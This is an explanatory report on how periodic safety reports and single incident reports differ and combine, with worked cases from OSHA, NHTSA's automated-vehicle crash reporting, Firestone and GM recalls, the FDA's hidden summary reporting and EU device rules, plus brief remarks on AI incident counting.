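# Periodic safety reports alongside individual incident reports

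## Single reports and periodic reports

A periodic safety report covers everything relevant to the safety of a product, workplace or service over a stated period, and an organisation files it on a schedule. A single report covers one incident and is usually due within hours or days after the incident is discovered. Laws on medicines, medical devices, banks, workplaces and, more recently, artificial intelligence require periodic reports and commonly require single reports as well.

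US workplace law requires both single and periodic reports. The federal rule in eCFR's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye* gives employers eight hours to report a work-related death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and 24 hours to report a hospitalization, an amputation or the loss of an eye. Once a year, employers also total the past year's injuries and illnesses on a summary form. California's SB 53 now combines the two kinds of report for frontier AI, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the reporting page of the state's emergency office. Alongside incident reports, developers submit a summary, normally every three months, of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

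A single report prompts a response to one event, such as an inspector visiting the site, an engineer saving the logs or the regulator warning other users. A periodic report prompts an evaluation of a whole period, to judge whether the risk is larger than it seemed a year ago and whether the precautions work. Medicines regulators deliberately keep these two jobs separate. In the EU, the periodic report on a medicine is called a periodic safety update report (PSUR). The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VII* (2013) tells companies to send urgent safety news by other routes. Detecting new problems is not the main purpose of a PSUR either, though the agency accepts that a review of the data may reveal some.

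Periodic reports are due on set dates. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that, for AI companies, a fixed schedule is probably simpler to enforce and easier to verify, since anyone can see when a report is late. Requiring a new report whenever something important changes could produce more informative reports, but the regulator would then depend on the company to notice the change and admit that it matters.

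### Four things that share a name

"Periodic reporting" can mean batches of single reports, tables of counts, evaluated summaries, or statistics that an authority compiles from the reports it has received. Each type supports different conclusions, so a reader who confuses them will draw the wrong conclusion.

A batch report is a set of single reports about minor incidents that are submitted together on a schedule. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, requires companies to report certain less severe crashes of automated vehicles by the 15th of the month after they learn of them, with a separate form for each crash. An investigator can study any one of those crashes in detail, but the reports have not been added up, and the batch alone doesn't show whether the month was a bad one.

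A table of counts gives totals without further analysis. OSHA's *Summary of Work-Related Injuries and Illnesses* (2004), the annual form for US workplaces, lists the number of deaths, the number of cases that kept someone away from work and the total days lost. A reader can therefore distinguish one injury that led to 40 days off work from 20 injuries that led to two days each, but cannot tell whether the same machine caused all 20.

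An evaluated summary contains data and the reporting organisation's conclusion from them. The PSUR is the standard example. On its page *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)*, the European Medicines Agency asks companies to critically analyse a medicine's risks and benefits and to decide whether the information given to doctors and patients needs to change. This is the only one of the four that requires the reporting organisation to say what it thinks the evidence means. The conclusion comes from the company that sells the medicine, so authorities assess the PSUR and may reach a different one.

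Finally, an authority can compile statistics. NHTSA turns the crash forms into public charts, with long warnings about how to read them on its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Companies do not have to tell the agency how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, so the charts do not adjust for either. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically may also report more crashes than one that hears of them only when a customer complains. One crash can appear twice if two companies report it and the agency cannot match their forms. The charts are good evidence of what companies have told NHTSA, but they do not reliably show whose cars crash most often.

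### Counts, exposure and under-reporting

An invented example shows how misleading a count can be. A company offers an AI agent that tidies files on its customers' computers. The agent sometimes deletes a file it should have kept, and customers can report this with a button. The company publishes a summary every three months.

| | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions run | 200,000 | 600,000 |
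| Deletions that customers reported | 40 | 60 |
| Reported deletions per 100,000 sessions | 20 | 10 |
| Share of deletions that customers reported | one half | one quarter |
| Deletions that really happened | 80 | 240 |
| Real deletions per 100,000 sessions | 40 | 40 |

The number of reports rose by half, while exposure, meaning the amount of use during which incidents could occur, tripled over the same months. The reported rate, or reports divided by exposure, therefore fell by half, which looks like good news despite the higher count.

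Neither impression is right. Suppose that engineers later check a sample of logs and find that customers reported half of the wrongful deletions in the first quarter and only a quarter of them in the second, because a redesign had buried the button in a menu. This is under-reporting, the failure of incidents that meet the criteria to reach the people who count them. Once the engineers correct for it, the agent turns out to have been exactly as dangerous in both quarters. The arithmetic behind the table is:

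reports received = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents reported

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) base their method in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* on this point. A raw count of AI incidents mixes the three factors on the right, so a change in any of them changes the total. They prefer trends to absolute levels because a steady bias distorts trends less. If customers had reported half of the deletions in both quarters, each reported rate would have been half the true one, but the comparison between the quarters would still have been correct. The problem in the example is that the share reported changed and the summary did not indicate this.

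The share of incidents that people report does change in practice, and it can be very low. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that doctors, patients and others report only 5% to 10% of harmful reactions to medicines, and notes that the share may differ between drugs and between serious and minor reactions. If so, no single factor can correct for underreporting in every case. Severe reactions can also go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, of which only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. Reports to the EU's database of drug reactions rose after 2012, which the German study attributes mainly to non-serious reports from people outside the health professions, following a change in the law.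 Someone who saw only the totals might have concluded that medicines were becoming more harmful.

The unit of counting can cause as much confusion as the share. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue built largely on news reports, for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching records for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that these records represented two harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Some of the 2025 records described one person, but three were composites, including one that drew on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users. The count of twelve is accurate for that year's records but nearly useless as a measure of harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether to count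 a recurring failure once or many times as an unsolved question.

Suppose that two of the 40 reports in the first quarter and 18 of the 60 in the second concerned backup folders. Tripled use alone would have produced about six, and the drop in reporting should have cut that to three. The 18 reports are a signal, which is a pattern in reports that suggests a new or changed risk and calls for investigation. An update may have changed how the agent treats backups, or perhaps one large customer pointed the agent at its archive and then filed most of the reports. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) gives the EU's definition of a signal, which requires information that suggests a possible causal link, or a new aspect of a known one, and is likely enough to justify checking. When EU regulators formally confirm a signal, they are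 only agreeing that it deserves further investigation.

### What only aggregates can show

An aggregate is data combined over many incidents, such as a count, a rate or a cumulative table. Six kinds of finding depend on it:

- Rates: a single report records an occasion when something went wrong, so it holds no information about the miles, hours or sessions in which nothing did.
- Trends: under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), manufacturers of medical devices must report a statistically significant rise in certain incidents that are not serious one by one, if the rise could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk.
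- Clusters of minor events: several small failures with one cause can reveal a weakness that none of them would reveal alone.
- Patterns across companies: the European Medicines Agency assesses together the PSURs on all medicines with the same active substance, whoever sells them, and so can see a problem that is spread thinly over several firms.
- Cumulative evidence: a PSUR sets the new data from one period beside everything already known, so that a few doubtful cases each year can add up to a convincing number.
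- Reports that should exist but do not: a missing report is invisible until someone compares the reports received with a list of those that were due.

Clusters of minor incidents are a particular worry with AI because one model may do a little harm in a very large number of places. Sidhu and colleagues note this as an argument for collecting reports of all incidents, whatever their severity, though this means more work for those who write and read them. EU financial regulators have found a method that takes less work. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), computer failures at a bank or other financial firm count together as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and jointly meet the criteria for a major incident. Most firms must check for such repeats every month. A firm that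 finds them files a single report based on several incidents, so the two kinds of reporting are less separate in practice than their definitions suggest.

Missing reports can outnumber the ones that arrive. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared OSHA's files with census data on businesses. It estimated that 459,000 workplaces should have sent in an injury summary for 2018 and that 212,000 (46%) did. OSHA uses these summaries to choose which workplaces to inspect, so a dangerous employer that sent nothing could escape attention, however carefully OSHA read the summaries it received.

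A missing report is easier to interpret when filing is required even if there is nothing to report. US employers must complete the annual summary even if nobody was hurt, so where a summary is due, a missing one always means that someone failed to file. NHTSA used to require a monthly filing from companies with nothing to report, but dropped that requirement in 2025. Now, a company that files nothing for a month may have had no reportable crash, not known about one, or broken the rules.

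### What aggregates lose

The most obvious drawback of periodic reports is delay. Companies have 70 days to submit a PSUR after the cut-off date for its data, or 90 days if it covers more than a year. A reaction on the first day of a twelve-month period may therefore be 14 months old when the authority reads about it in the PSUR. This delay does great harm unless companies have already reported the urgent cases individually.

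Periodic reports also leave out detail about individual cases, partly by design. Under EU rules, companies should not routinely list individual cases in a periodic safety update report (PSUR), because its purpose is assessment and a long list would obscure the argument. As a result, a reader who doubts the company's interpretation of a group of cases often cannot check it from the report alone.

Reducing single reports to totals removes the detail and, with it, most of the causal explanation. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish the causal analysis of one incident, which reconstructs what happened and why, from analysis across many incidents, which looks for recurring contributors and trends. For an AI agent, the reconstruction may have to cover the training data, the instructions and tools the agent had, and the point at which it misread a request. An investigator needs activity logs for that,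 and a total of 60 deletions contains none of this information. The same problem arises with medicines. To judge whether a signal is real, EU assessors consider the number of cases in relation to the number of patients exposed, which is aggregate evidence. They also consider whether the reaction followed the dose, whether it stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether something else could explain it. Those facts are in the individual case reports. An organisation that discards its single reports after counting them can still find signals but will lack the evidence needed to explain them.

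## Deciding which vehicle crashes are reported at once

Companies that run automated cars learn of crashes ranging from fatal collisions to scratched bumpers, and a regulator has to decide which ones they must report promptly. NHTSA sets these rules in its Third Amended Standing General Order, in force since June 2025. The order applies to about a hundred named manufacturers, developers and operators, and covers two technologies. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in a driverless robotaxi, does all the driving within set conditions. A Level 2 advanced driver assistance system (Level 2 ADAS) can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must constantly supervise it.

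### Five days, the fifteenth, or never

A crash has to pass two tests before its severity matters. It must have happened on a publicly accessible road in the United States, and the system must have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. After that, the outcome decides the deadline:

| What happened | ADS | Level 2 ADAS |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital for treatment, a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or an airbag inflated | Five days | Five days |
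| None of these, but a vehicle needed towing | Five days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | 15th of next month | No report |
| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less, and the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of next month | No report |
| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

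The airbag deployment or tow that triggers a report can involve any vehicle in the crash. The order also covers an automated vehicle that touched nothing but contributed, or allegedly contributed, to someone else's collision. For example, if it brakes abruptly and the van behind swerves into a cyclist, the company has five days to report the crash.

The $1,000 test excludes fewer crashes than it seems to. If a robotaxi backs into a bollard and does $200 of damage, the crash must still be reported because the robotaxi struck an object. If a delivery van rolls into the same robotaxi at a red light and does the same damage, nobody has to report it. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice defending the order, the aim was to filter out many of the crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated one. The carmakers' trade body, the Alliance for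 Automotive Innovation (2026), wants to drop all ADS crashes below $1,000. It also points out that a small knock to a car fitted with ADS sensors can easily cost more than that, so whether a crash reaches the threshold depends partly on the price of the parts.

In 2025 the deadline for reporting a death, a hospital case or a crash involving a vulnerable road user changed from one day to five. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available through weekends and holidays, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly after a particularly notable crash, without waiting to file the form. The one-day deadline therefore had very little benefit. With a much longer deadline, however, evidence could have disappeared before investigators asked for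 it.

NHTSA chose monthly over quarterly reports for the milder ADS crashes because the technology changes quickly. A company can send new driving software to its whole fleet overnight, so a quarterly report might describe driving behavior that an update has already changed.

Both deadlines run from when the company has notice of a crash, which may be long after the crash itself. Notice includes unverified allegations from any source, such as a lawsuit or a news story. But a company that doesn't look for crashes may not learn of them. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford learned of one, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of the other, in Philadelphia, a month later, when investigators contacted the company.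 Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that programme to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants any company that is technically able to monitor its vehicles to be required to find and report their crashes. NHTSA replied that its definition already covers information from any source and in any form. That doesn't really answer the objection, which is about information the company never receives.

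If a company reported a crash within five days and later learns something materially new about it, it must file an updated report by the 15th of the following month, but only if the new information affects one of nine listed fields, such as the severity of the injuries, whether the system was engaged, or the narrative. The updated report must be complete in itself. NHTSA expects updates for 9% of Level 2 reports and 4% of ADS reports, and suggests that first reports on automated vehicles can usually be detailed because these vehicles carry more sensors and record more data.

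Since companies no longer have to file when they have nothing to report, NHTSA relies on police reports, news stories and complaints from vehicle owners to notice when one has left out a crash. These sources may well reveal an unreported fatal crash, but are much less likely to reveal a scrape in a car park.

### A month's crashes, one form at a time

The filings due on the 15th of each month are batches of individual crash reports. A company with six minor crashes in June submits six forms in July, each with the same questions as the five-day form. A company has 45 days to report a crash it hears of on July 1, but only 15 days for one it hears of on July 31.

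In May 2026 NHTSA estimated how many reports the order would produce each year:

| Type of report | Reports a year | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| ADS, within five days | 2,810 | 5,628 |
| ADS, by the 15th of the next month | 2,615 | 5,226 |
| Level 2 ADAS, within five days | 3,704 | 7,396 |
| Updates to five-day reports | 445 | 956 |

The work comes to 19,208 hours, including two hours for setting up new accounts, down from 31,319 under the previous version of the order, and costs the companies about $2.4 million. These figures are forecasts, which NHTSA based partly on past filings. Slightly more than half of the ADS crashes fall into the urgent category, which has a five-day deadline. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation notes that an inflated airbag is the criterion that crashes most often meet.

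The Alliance also says that NHTSA has measured the wrong thing. The agency allows two hours to compile and submit each report, but a carmaker must first examine every crash it hears about to see whether it qualifies. Under an older reporting scheme, manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices of deaths, injuries and property damage for the years 2018 to 2022, and someone would have to screen cases like these for signs of Level 2 use. The complaint seems fair, because NHTSA multiplies the hours per report by the number of reports submitted, which leaves out time spent on crashes that turn out not to qualify. But the Alliance does not estimate the extra hours, and many of the 18,000 cases involved cars without a Level 2 system.

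### What NHTSA declined to collect

NHTSA received fourteen comments, four of them from one person, on its plan to extend the order. Most supported an extension, including the comment from AAMVA, which represents state motor vehicle agencies, but commenters asked for conflicting changes. The Alliance wanted to end Level 2 reporting, shorten the 30-second window to five seconds and count the five days as business days. *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (Marsh, 2026) objected that the word "crash" covers many events that a manufacturer cannot influence. Consumer Reports wanted less secrecy about crash narratives, parts of which companies can ask NHTSA to withhold as confidential business information.

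Several commenters wanted exposure data. Virginia's transport department, VDOT, asked for the miles that automated vehicles drive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body, asked for every fleet's monthly mileage, broken down by location (IIHS, 2026).

NHTSA refused to require mileage. It said the order is an early-warning mechanism for finding defects through individual crash reports and is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies. It also said that adding mileage would change the order's focus and add to its burden, and that investigators can ask a company for mileage once they have a reason to. NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses and of cases where the automation avoided an impact, because these would add to the burden too.

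An investigation that NHTSA opened on May 6, 2026 supports the agency's view of what the order is for. Inside Global Tech (2026) reports that crash reports from Avride, a company running automated cars in Texas, together with video footage, led NHTSA to examine how the system changes lanes, responds to vehicles in or entering the lane ahead, and responds to stationary objects that partly block the lane. Staff needed to compare the crash reports to see what the crashes had in common, but they didn't need to know how far Avride's cars had driven. They would need the mileage to say whether Avride's cars crash more often than anyone else's, or more often than they did last year.

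The refusal to collect near misses is easier to defend for individual reports than for totals. Each form takes two hours, so reporting every emergency stop would overwhelm both the companies and the agency. A monthly count taken automatically from vehicle logs would require far less work, although the companies would first have to agree on how to define a near miss.

Mileage alone would not have made the crash data comparable with human driving either. When IIHS used the reports to compare driverless cars with human drivers, it excluded 25% of the unique records it investigated because the incident was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there had been no crash. It judged 78% of the remaining crashes less severe than those that people typically report to the police, which left only about 16 or 17 of every 100 records to compare. IIHS would like each published record to show whether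 it came in on the five-day or the monthly track, because the five-day criteria are closer to the severity at which people call the police.

The order runs for three years from April 2025, so it does not need renewal yet. Separately, federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office before they collect information. NHTSA's approval dated from March 2023 and lasted three years. In early March 2026 NHTSA still described the collection as "currently approved", but by late May it was asking the budget office to reinstate a "previously approved" one for another three years. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary of the plans published that July, still lists this as a proposed rule.

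### What mileage makes possible

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, voluntarily publishes its mileage. Its researchers used this mileage to calculate crash rates in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2024), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They counted the crashes Waymo had reported to NHTSA in which no human driver was in the car, and divided that count by the miles driven without a human driver. For comparison, they calculated human crash rates from police records and public estimates of traffic in the areas where Waymo operates.

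Waymo's cars had 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.8 for human drivers. Over 7.1 million miles, that is about four crashes, where human drivers would have had about twenty. The gap was proportionally smaller for crashes reported to the police, at 2.1 per million miles compared with 4.68. The researchers counted crashes regardless of fault, and they raised the human injury rate to allow for crashes missing from police records. That adjustment is necessary, but it is an estimate, and a larger one makes Waymo look better.

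Four or so crashes are too few to show which kinds of crash the cars avoid. A second study by Kusano and colleagues, published in the same journal in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. They also had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists, and 96% fewer with other vehicles at junctions. The distance was still too short to compare death rates. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so average human driving would be expected to result in less than one death over 56.7 million miles.

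Waymo supplies the mileage and employs most of the researchers, which is an obvious reason to question the results. NHTSA's crash database has no mileage figures, so nobody can use it to check Waymo's. A 10% error in the mileage would barely change the result. To hide an injury rate equal to the human one in the first study, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage almost fivefold, which would be hard to conceal from the cities and state regulators that watch its fleet. The choice of human benchmark is a more serious concern, because experts can reasonably disagree about which roads, vehicles and drivers make a fair comparison, and Waymo's own staff made most of those decisions.

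Another weakness of voluntary disclosure is that a company with a poor record has little reason to publish its mileage. Readers can therefore compare Waymo with human drivers but often can't compare it with its competitors, even if Waymo's own figures are perfect. Mandatory mileage reports of the kind IIHS wants would fix this.

### California's two sets of reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has long required companies that test automated vehicles to file both individual and periodic reports. A company must report a collision within ten days if it caused any property damage, injury or death. Once a year, it must also report how many miles its test vehicles drove in automated mode and each "disengagement", meaning that the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. The collision reports show what went wrong in a particular crash, and the annual mileage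 provides the measure of exposure that NHTSA's order lacks.

Disengagements per mile were a poor measure of safety. A cautious test driver takes over more often than a bold one, and a company that tests on crowded streets will look worse than one that stays on quiet roads. The annual reports also cover only testing, so they leave out a company's miles once it moves to commercial service. In April 2025 the department proposed to collect different periodic data, including system failures, vehicles that stop and cannot continue, and hard braking. Data on hard braking would be similar to the near-miss data that NHTSA later declined to collect.

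### Quarterly counts since the Firestone failures

NHTSA does run a true aggregate scheme, called Early Warning Reports, but it is older than automated cars. In the late 1990s, the treads of certain Firestone tyres came apart at speed, often on Ford Explorers, and many of the vehicles rolled over. NHTSA eventually linked 271 US deaths to the tyres. Parts of the pattern were visible well before the recall of August 2000. Sam Boyden, a claims analyst at the insurer State Farm, told NHTSA about 21 tread failures in 1998. Ford began replacing the tyres in Saudi Arabia in 1999, but US law did not require it to tell NHTSA. Congress responded with the TREAD Act of 2000, which led to Early Warning Reports.

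Every quarter, larger manufacturers of cars and light trucks send NHTSA counts of the consumer complaints, warranty claims, property-damage claims and field reports they have received, broken down by model, model year and type of component. A field report is an account of a fault from a dealer, a fleet owner or the company's own staff. In the same filing, manufacturers list claims and notices about deaths and injuries one by one and state how many vehicles of each model they have made, which gives a rough measure of exposure.

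The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that Early Warning Reports and complaints from owners would give NHTSA enough information about Level 2 systems without the Standing General Order. NHTSA gives good reasons to doubt this in its supporting statements. The reports do not identify which vehicles have an ADS or a Level 2 system. They include a fatal crash only after someone has made a claim or alleged a defect, and they are filed quarterly, which is too late for investigators who need to examine the vehicle.

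The defective ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other General Motors cars could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM began its recall in 2014, about a decade after its engineers first encountered the problem, even though quarterly Early Warning Reports had existed for most of that time. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

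*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), by the US transport department's inspector general, describes what had gone wrong. Manufacturers had to sort faults in thousands of parts into about two dozen broad categories, and had considerable freedom in choosing among them. A switch that stalls the engine and disables the airbags could plausibly go under several categories, which would spread one defect over several unremarkable totals. NHTSA did not verify that the data were complete or correct. Its statistical tests had no baseline showing what the numbers would look like without a defect, so staff could not reliably tell a real rise from chance. Some of the people who interpreted the results told the auditors they had no training in statistics.

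GM told NHTSA that none of the listed components was involved in one fatal Cobalt crash. A Wisconsin state trooper who investigated the crash pointed to both the ignition switch and the airbags in a report. NHTSA had that report by 2007, seven years before the recall, but its staff missed the connection.

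## Replacing single reports with summaries for medical devices

Early Warning Reports supplement the other information that NHTSA receives. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, took a riskier approach by letting some manufacturers send periodic summaries in place of single reports. This went on for about two decades, and very few people outside the agency knew.

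Device makers normally have 30 days to send the FDA a single report after learning that a product may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that harmed nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The deadline is five working days when a problem needs urgent action to protect public health. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE, which doctors, researchers and hospital advisers search for signs of safety problems.

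### A spreadsheet that only the FDA could read

The idea for the summaries came from overworked staff at the FDA, where about 15 people were reviewing thousands of device reports a month, many of them almost identical. Larry Kessler, an FDA official at the time, later called the work "mind-numbing". The resulting programme, Alternative Summary Reporting, let manufacturers ask for an exemption from filing single reports of certain events that the FDA already knew well for that device. In *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, Jeff Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, counts 108 such exemptions from 1997 onwards. Companies still had to report deaths individually, but the exemptions could cover serious injuries.

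An exempted company sent a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year, with one line for each event. The lines consisted mainly of codes, which could be ambiguous. The FDA's *Center for Devices and Radiological Health; Medical Devices and Combination Products* (2017) gives the example of an event coded for both corrosion and an electrical fault. Either may have caused the other, or nobody may know which came first. Each company had described the types of event in words when it applied for its exemption, which helped FDA staff interpret the codes.

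The spreadsheets went into an internal database, not into MAUDE. According to Kessler, the FDA published the list of exempted devices when the programme was new, but by 2019 it would not give journalists a complete list. Someone searching MAUDE therefore could not tell whether a device had few reports because it rarely failed or because its maker had an exemption.

### Staplers, staples and breast implants

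*Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, a March 2019 article by KFF Health News (then Kaiser Health News), revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the internal database since 2016. The programme had covered about 100 kinds of device over the years. Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, had never heard of the programme, and neither had any of the device experts at the ECRI Institute, a non-profit that advises hospitals on dangerous equipment.

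Summary reporting kept many malfunctions of surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue, out of the public record. In 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the internal database received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, had searched MAUDE after a stapler locked up during an appendix operation and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Becker's Hospital Review's *56K surgical stapler malfunctions were hidden from public* reports that the FDA later counted more than 110,000 stapler malfunctions and injuries for 2011 to 2018, including over 56,000 malfunctions that the public could not see.

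The end of an exemption could also mislead people. Medtronic, which owns the stapler maker Covidien, reported 1,000 malfunctions and injuries involving its surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption had ended. Most of the rise probably came from a change in where the reports went, though the staples may also have become somewhat more dangerous.

ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, found that breast implant makers had also used summaries to keep thousands of apparent injuries out of public view. Later FDA disclosures raised the number to more than 350,000.

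The FDA had also created exemptions for injuries alleged in lawsuits and for cases recorded in patient registries. A public report of one injury from pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs, could come with an unpublished spreadsheet of as many as 1,175 injured patients. Makers of heart devices could report hundreds of deaths in one filing. They had a reasonable argument for this, since registries often remove patients' names, and a company that reported each death separately might report some twice. But anyone counting entries in MAUDE would have counted those hundreds of deaths as one.

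The FDA defended the summaries by saying that its staff read them, and that spending less time on familiar problems left more for new ones. This answers the charge that nobody was watching, but it doesn't help a surgeon choosing a stapler. The stapler case also raises doubts about how well the FDA used the summaries. It had been receiving them for well over a decade, but it began a review of stapler safety soon after the news story and tightened its oversight later.

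The FDA had begun to wind the programme down in 2017, when it revoked most of the exemptions and required the remaining companies to file a public "companion" report giving the total number of events each quarter. It still accepted more than 190,000 injury reports and 45,000 malfunction reports through the programme in the first nine months of 2018, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. The FDA announced the end of all summary reporting for breast implants on May 2, 2019, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Quietly Sunsetting Summary Reporting Program For Adverse Events*. In June it revoked the last 13 exemptions, which covered dental implants, implantable defibrillators and pacemaker electrodes, and released the data from 1999 onwards. Lupkin (2019), reporting for Kaiser Health News, found 5.7 million incidents in the release, with blood glucose meters accounting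 for more than any other device. ICIJ and MedTech Dive, a trade publication, both gave a total of over six million.

### Malfunction summaries since 2018

By then the FDA already had a replacement, the Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program, which began in August 2018. In 2007 Congress had told the FDA to accept quarterly summaries of malfunctions in most lower-risk devices, but the law allowed exceptions to protect public health, and in 2011 the FDA used them to keep requiring single reports for all of these devices. It then ran a pilot, in which companies cut the number of reports they filed by over 87%, before starting the program.

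This programme covers malfunctions in more than 5,600 types of device, including some high-risk ones such as mechanical heart valves. It excludes deaths and serious injuries, which companies must always report individually. A new type of device is normally ineligible for its first two years, when the FDA most needs prompt and detailed reports. Companies with eligible devices can start filing summaries without applying.

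Suppose a company makes two models of an eligible pump. From January through March, it learns of 40 battery failures and 25 silent alarms on the first model, and ten silent alarms on the second. It must file three summaries by April 30, because each one may cover only one brand, one model and one kind of problem. Each summary gives the number of events, describes them and explains what the company found when it investigated. If the company discovers in May that one of the battery failures seriously injured a patient, it has 30 days to file a single report of the injury. At the same time, it must correct the battery summary from 40 events to 39, so that the total across all the reports stays at 75.

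In *Medical Devices and Device-Led Combination Products; Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program* (2018), the order that created the programme, the FDA rejected some commenters' proposal to combine malfunctions across a whole product family, because products in one family can have different parts and fail for different reasons. The agency also expects companies to use the most specific code that fits, such as "insulation issue" rather than "electrical issue". Broad categories were one weakness of NHTSA's Early Warning Reports.

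The FDA's *Medical Devices and Device-Led Combination Products; Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting for Manufacturers* (2024) sets out the current terms. A company must return to single reports in five situations:

- It has filed an urgent five-day report, in which case later malfunctions of the same kind need single reports until the FDA is satisfied with the remedy.
- It is recalling the device, or correcting it in use, to reduce a risk to health. Single reports of that malfunction continue until the recall ends.
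- The FDA has told it that a public health problem calls for faster or fuller information.
- The FDA has barred it from the programme, for example for breaking the reporting rules.
- A device has malfunctioned in a way that the company has never reported for it before. Only the first such event needs a single report.

Manufacturers objected most to the rule on recalls. Some argued that it would discourage voluntary recalls and duplicate what the FDA learns from the recall itself. The FDA kept the rule because it uses the reports to judge whether a recall is working. However, it exempted the least serious recalls and dropped a plan to require single reports for 90 days after a recall ended.

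The summaries appear in MAUDE, which fixes the worst fault of the old programme, but they arrive later than single reports would. The FDA may not hear until April 30 about a malfunction that the company learned of on January 1. One MAUDE entry can also represent hundreds of events. The total has had its own field only since August 2024; before that, it was in the written description. Researchers who count entries instead of adding up the totals will still greatly undercount events.

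The law firm Epstein Becker Green complains that the public could not see others' proposals for eligible devices in time to comment on them, and that the FDA's reasons for its final list remained unclear. Industry groups also asked for clearer criteria. In its final guidance of 2024, the FDA added some detail on how it decides which devices are eligible.

### The three European tools

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) provides for three kinds of pooled report. It sorts devices by risk from class I, the lowest, through IIa and IIb to class III.

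| Report | What it covers | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic summary report (Article 87) | Similar serious incidents with the same device or type of device | On a schedule agreed with the authority |
| Trend report (Article 88) | A significant rise in incidents that are not serious, or in expected side effects | When the company finds the rise |
| PSUR (Article 86) | The safety evidence on a device in class IIa or above | At least yearly for classes IIb and III, and every two years for class IIa |

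Only the periodic summary report replaces single reports that a company would otherwise have to file. A company can use it only if it knows the root cause or has taken corrective action, or if the incidents are common and well documented. The authority must also agree to the format, content and frequency of the summaries, whereas an American company can start without such agreement. Article 87 is looser than the American programme in that it has no general exclusion for deaths or injuries.

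For a trend report, the company compares the frequency and severity of these minor or predictable events with what it expected, using a method set out in advance in its surveillance plan. This gives European authorities a baseline, which NHTSA's analysts lacked for their quarterly counts. But the baseline comes from the manufacturer, and a company that expects many side effects will seldom have to report an increase.

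The device PSUR resembles the one for medicines and does not replace individual incident reports. It includes the company's conclusions about benefits and risks, the action it has taken, its sales and an estimate of how many people use the device. A notified body, an independent organisation that certifies devices, must review the PSUR for class III and implantable devices.

These rules may soon change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro* of December 16, 2025 aims to reduce the regulation's burden. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), companies would update PSURs for classes IIb and III after the first year and then every two years, or when something significant changed, and PSURs for class IIa only when necessary. The deadline for single reports of less critical serious incidents would double from 15 days to 30, but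 A&O Shearman, another law firm, notes that the longer deadline would not apply to deaths, serious deterioration in someone's health or threats to public health.

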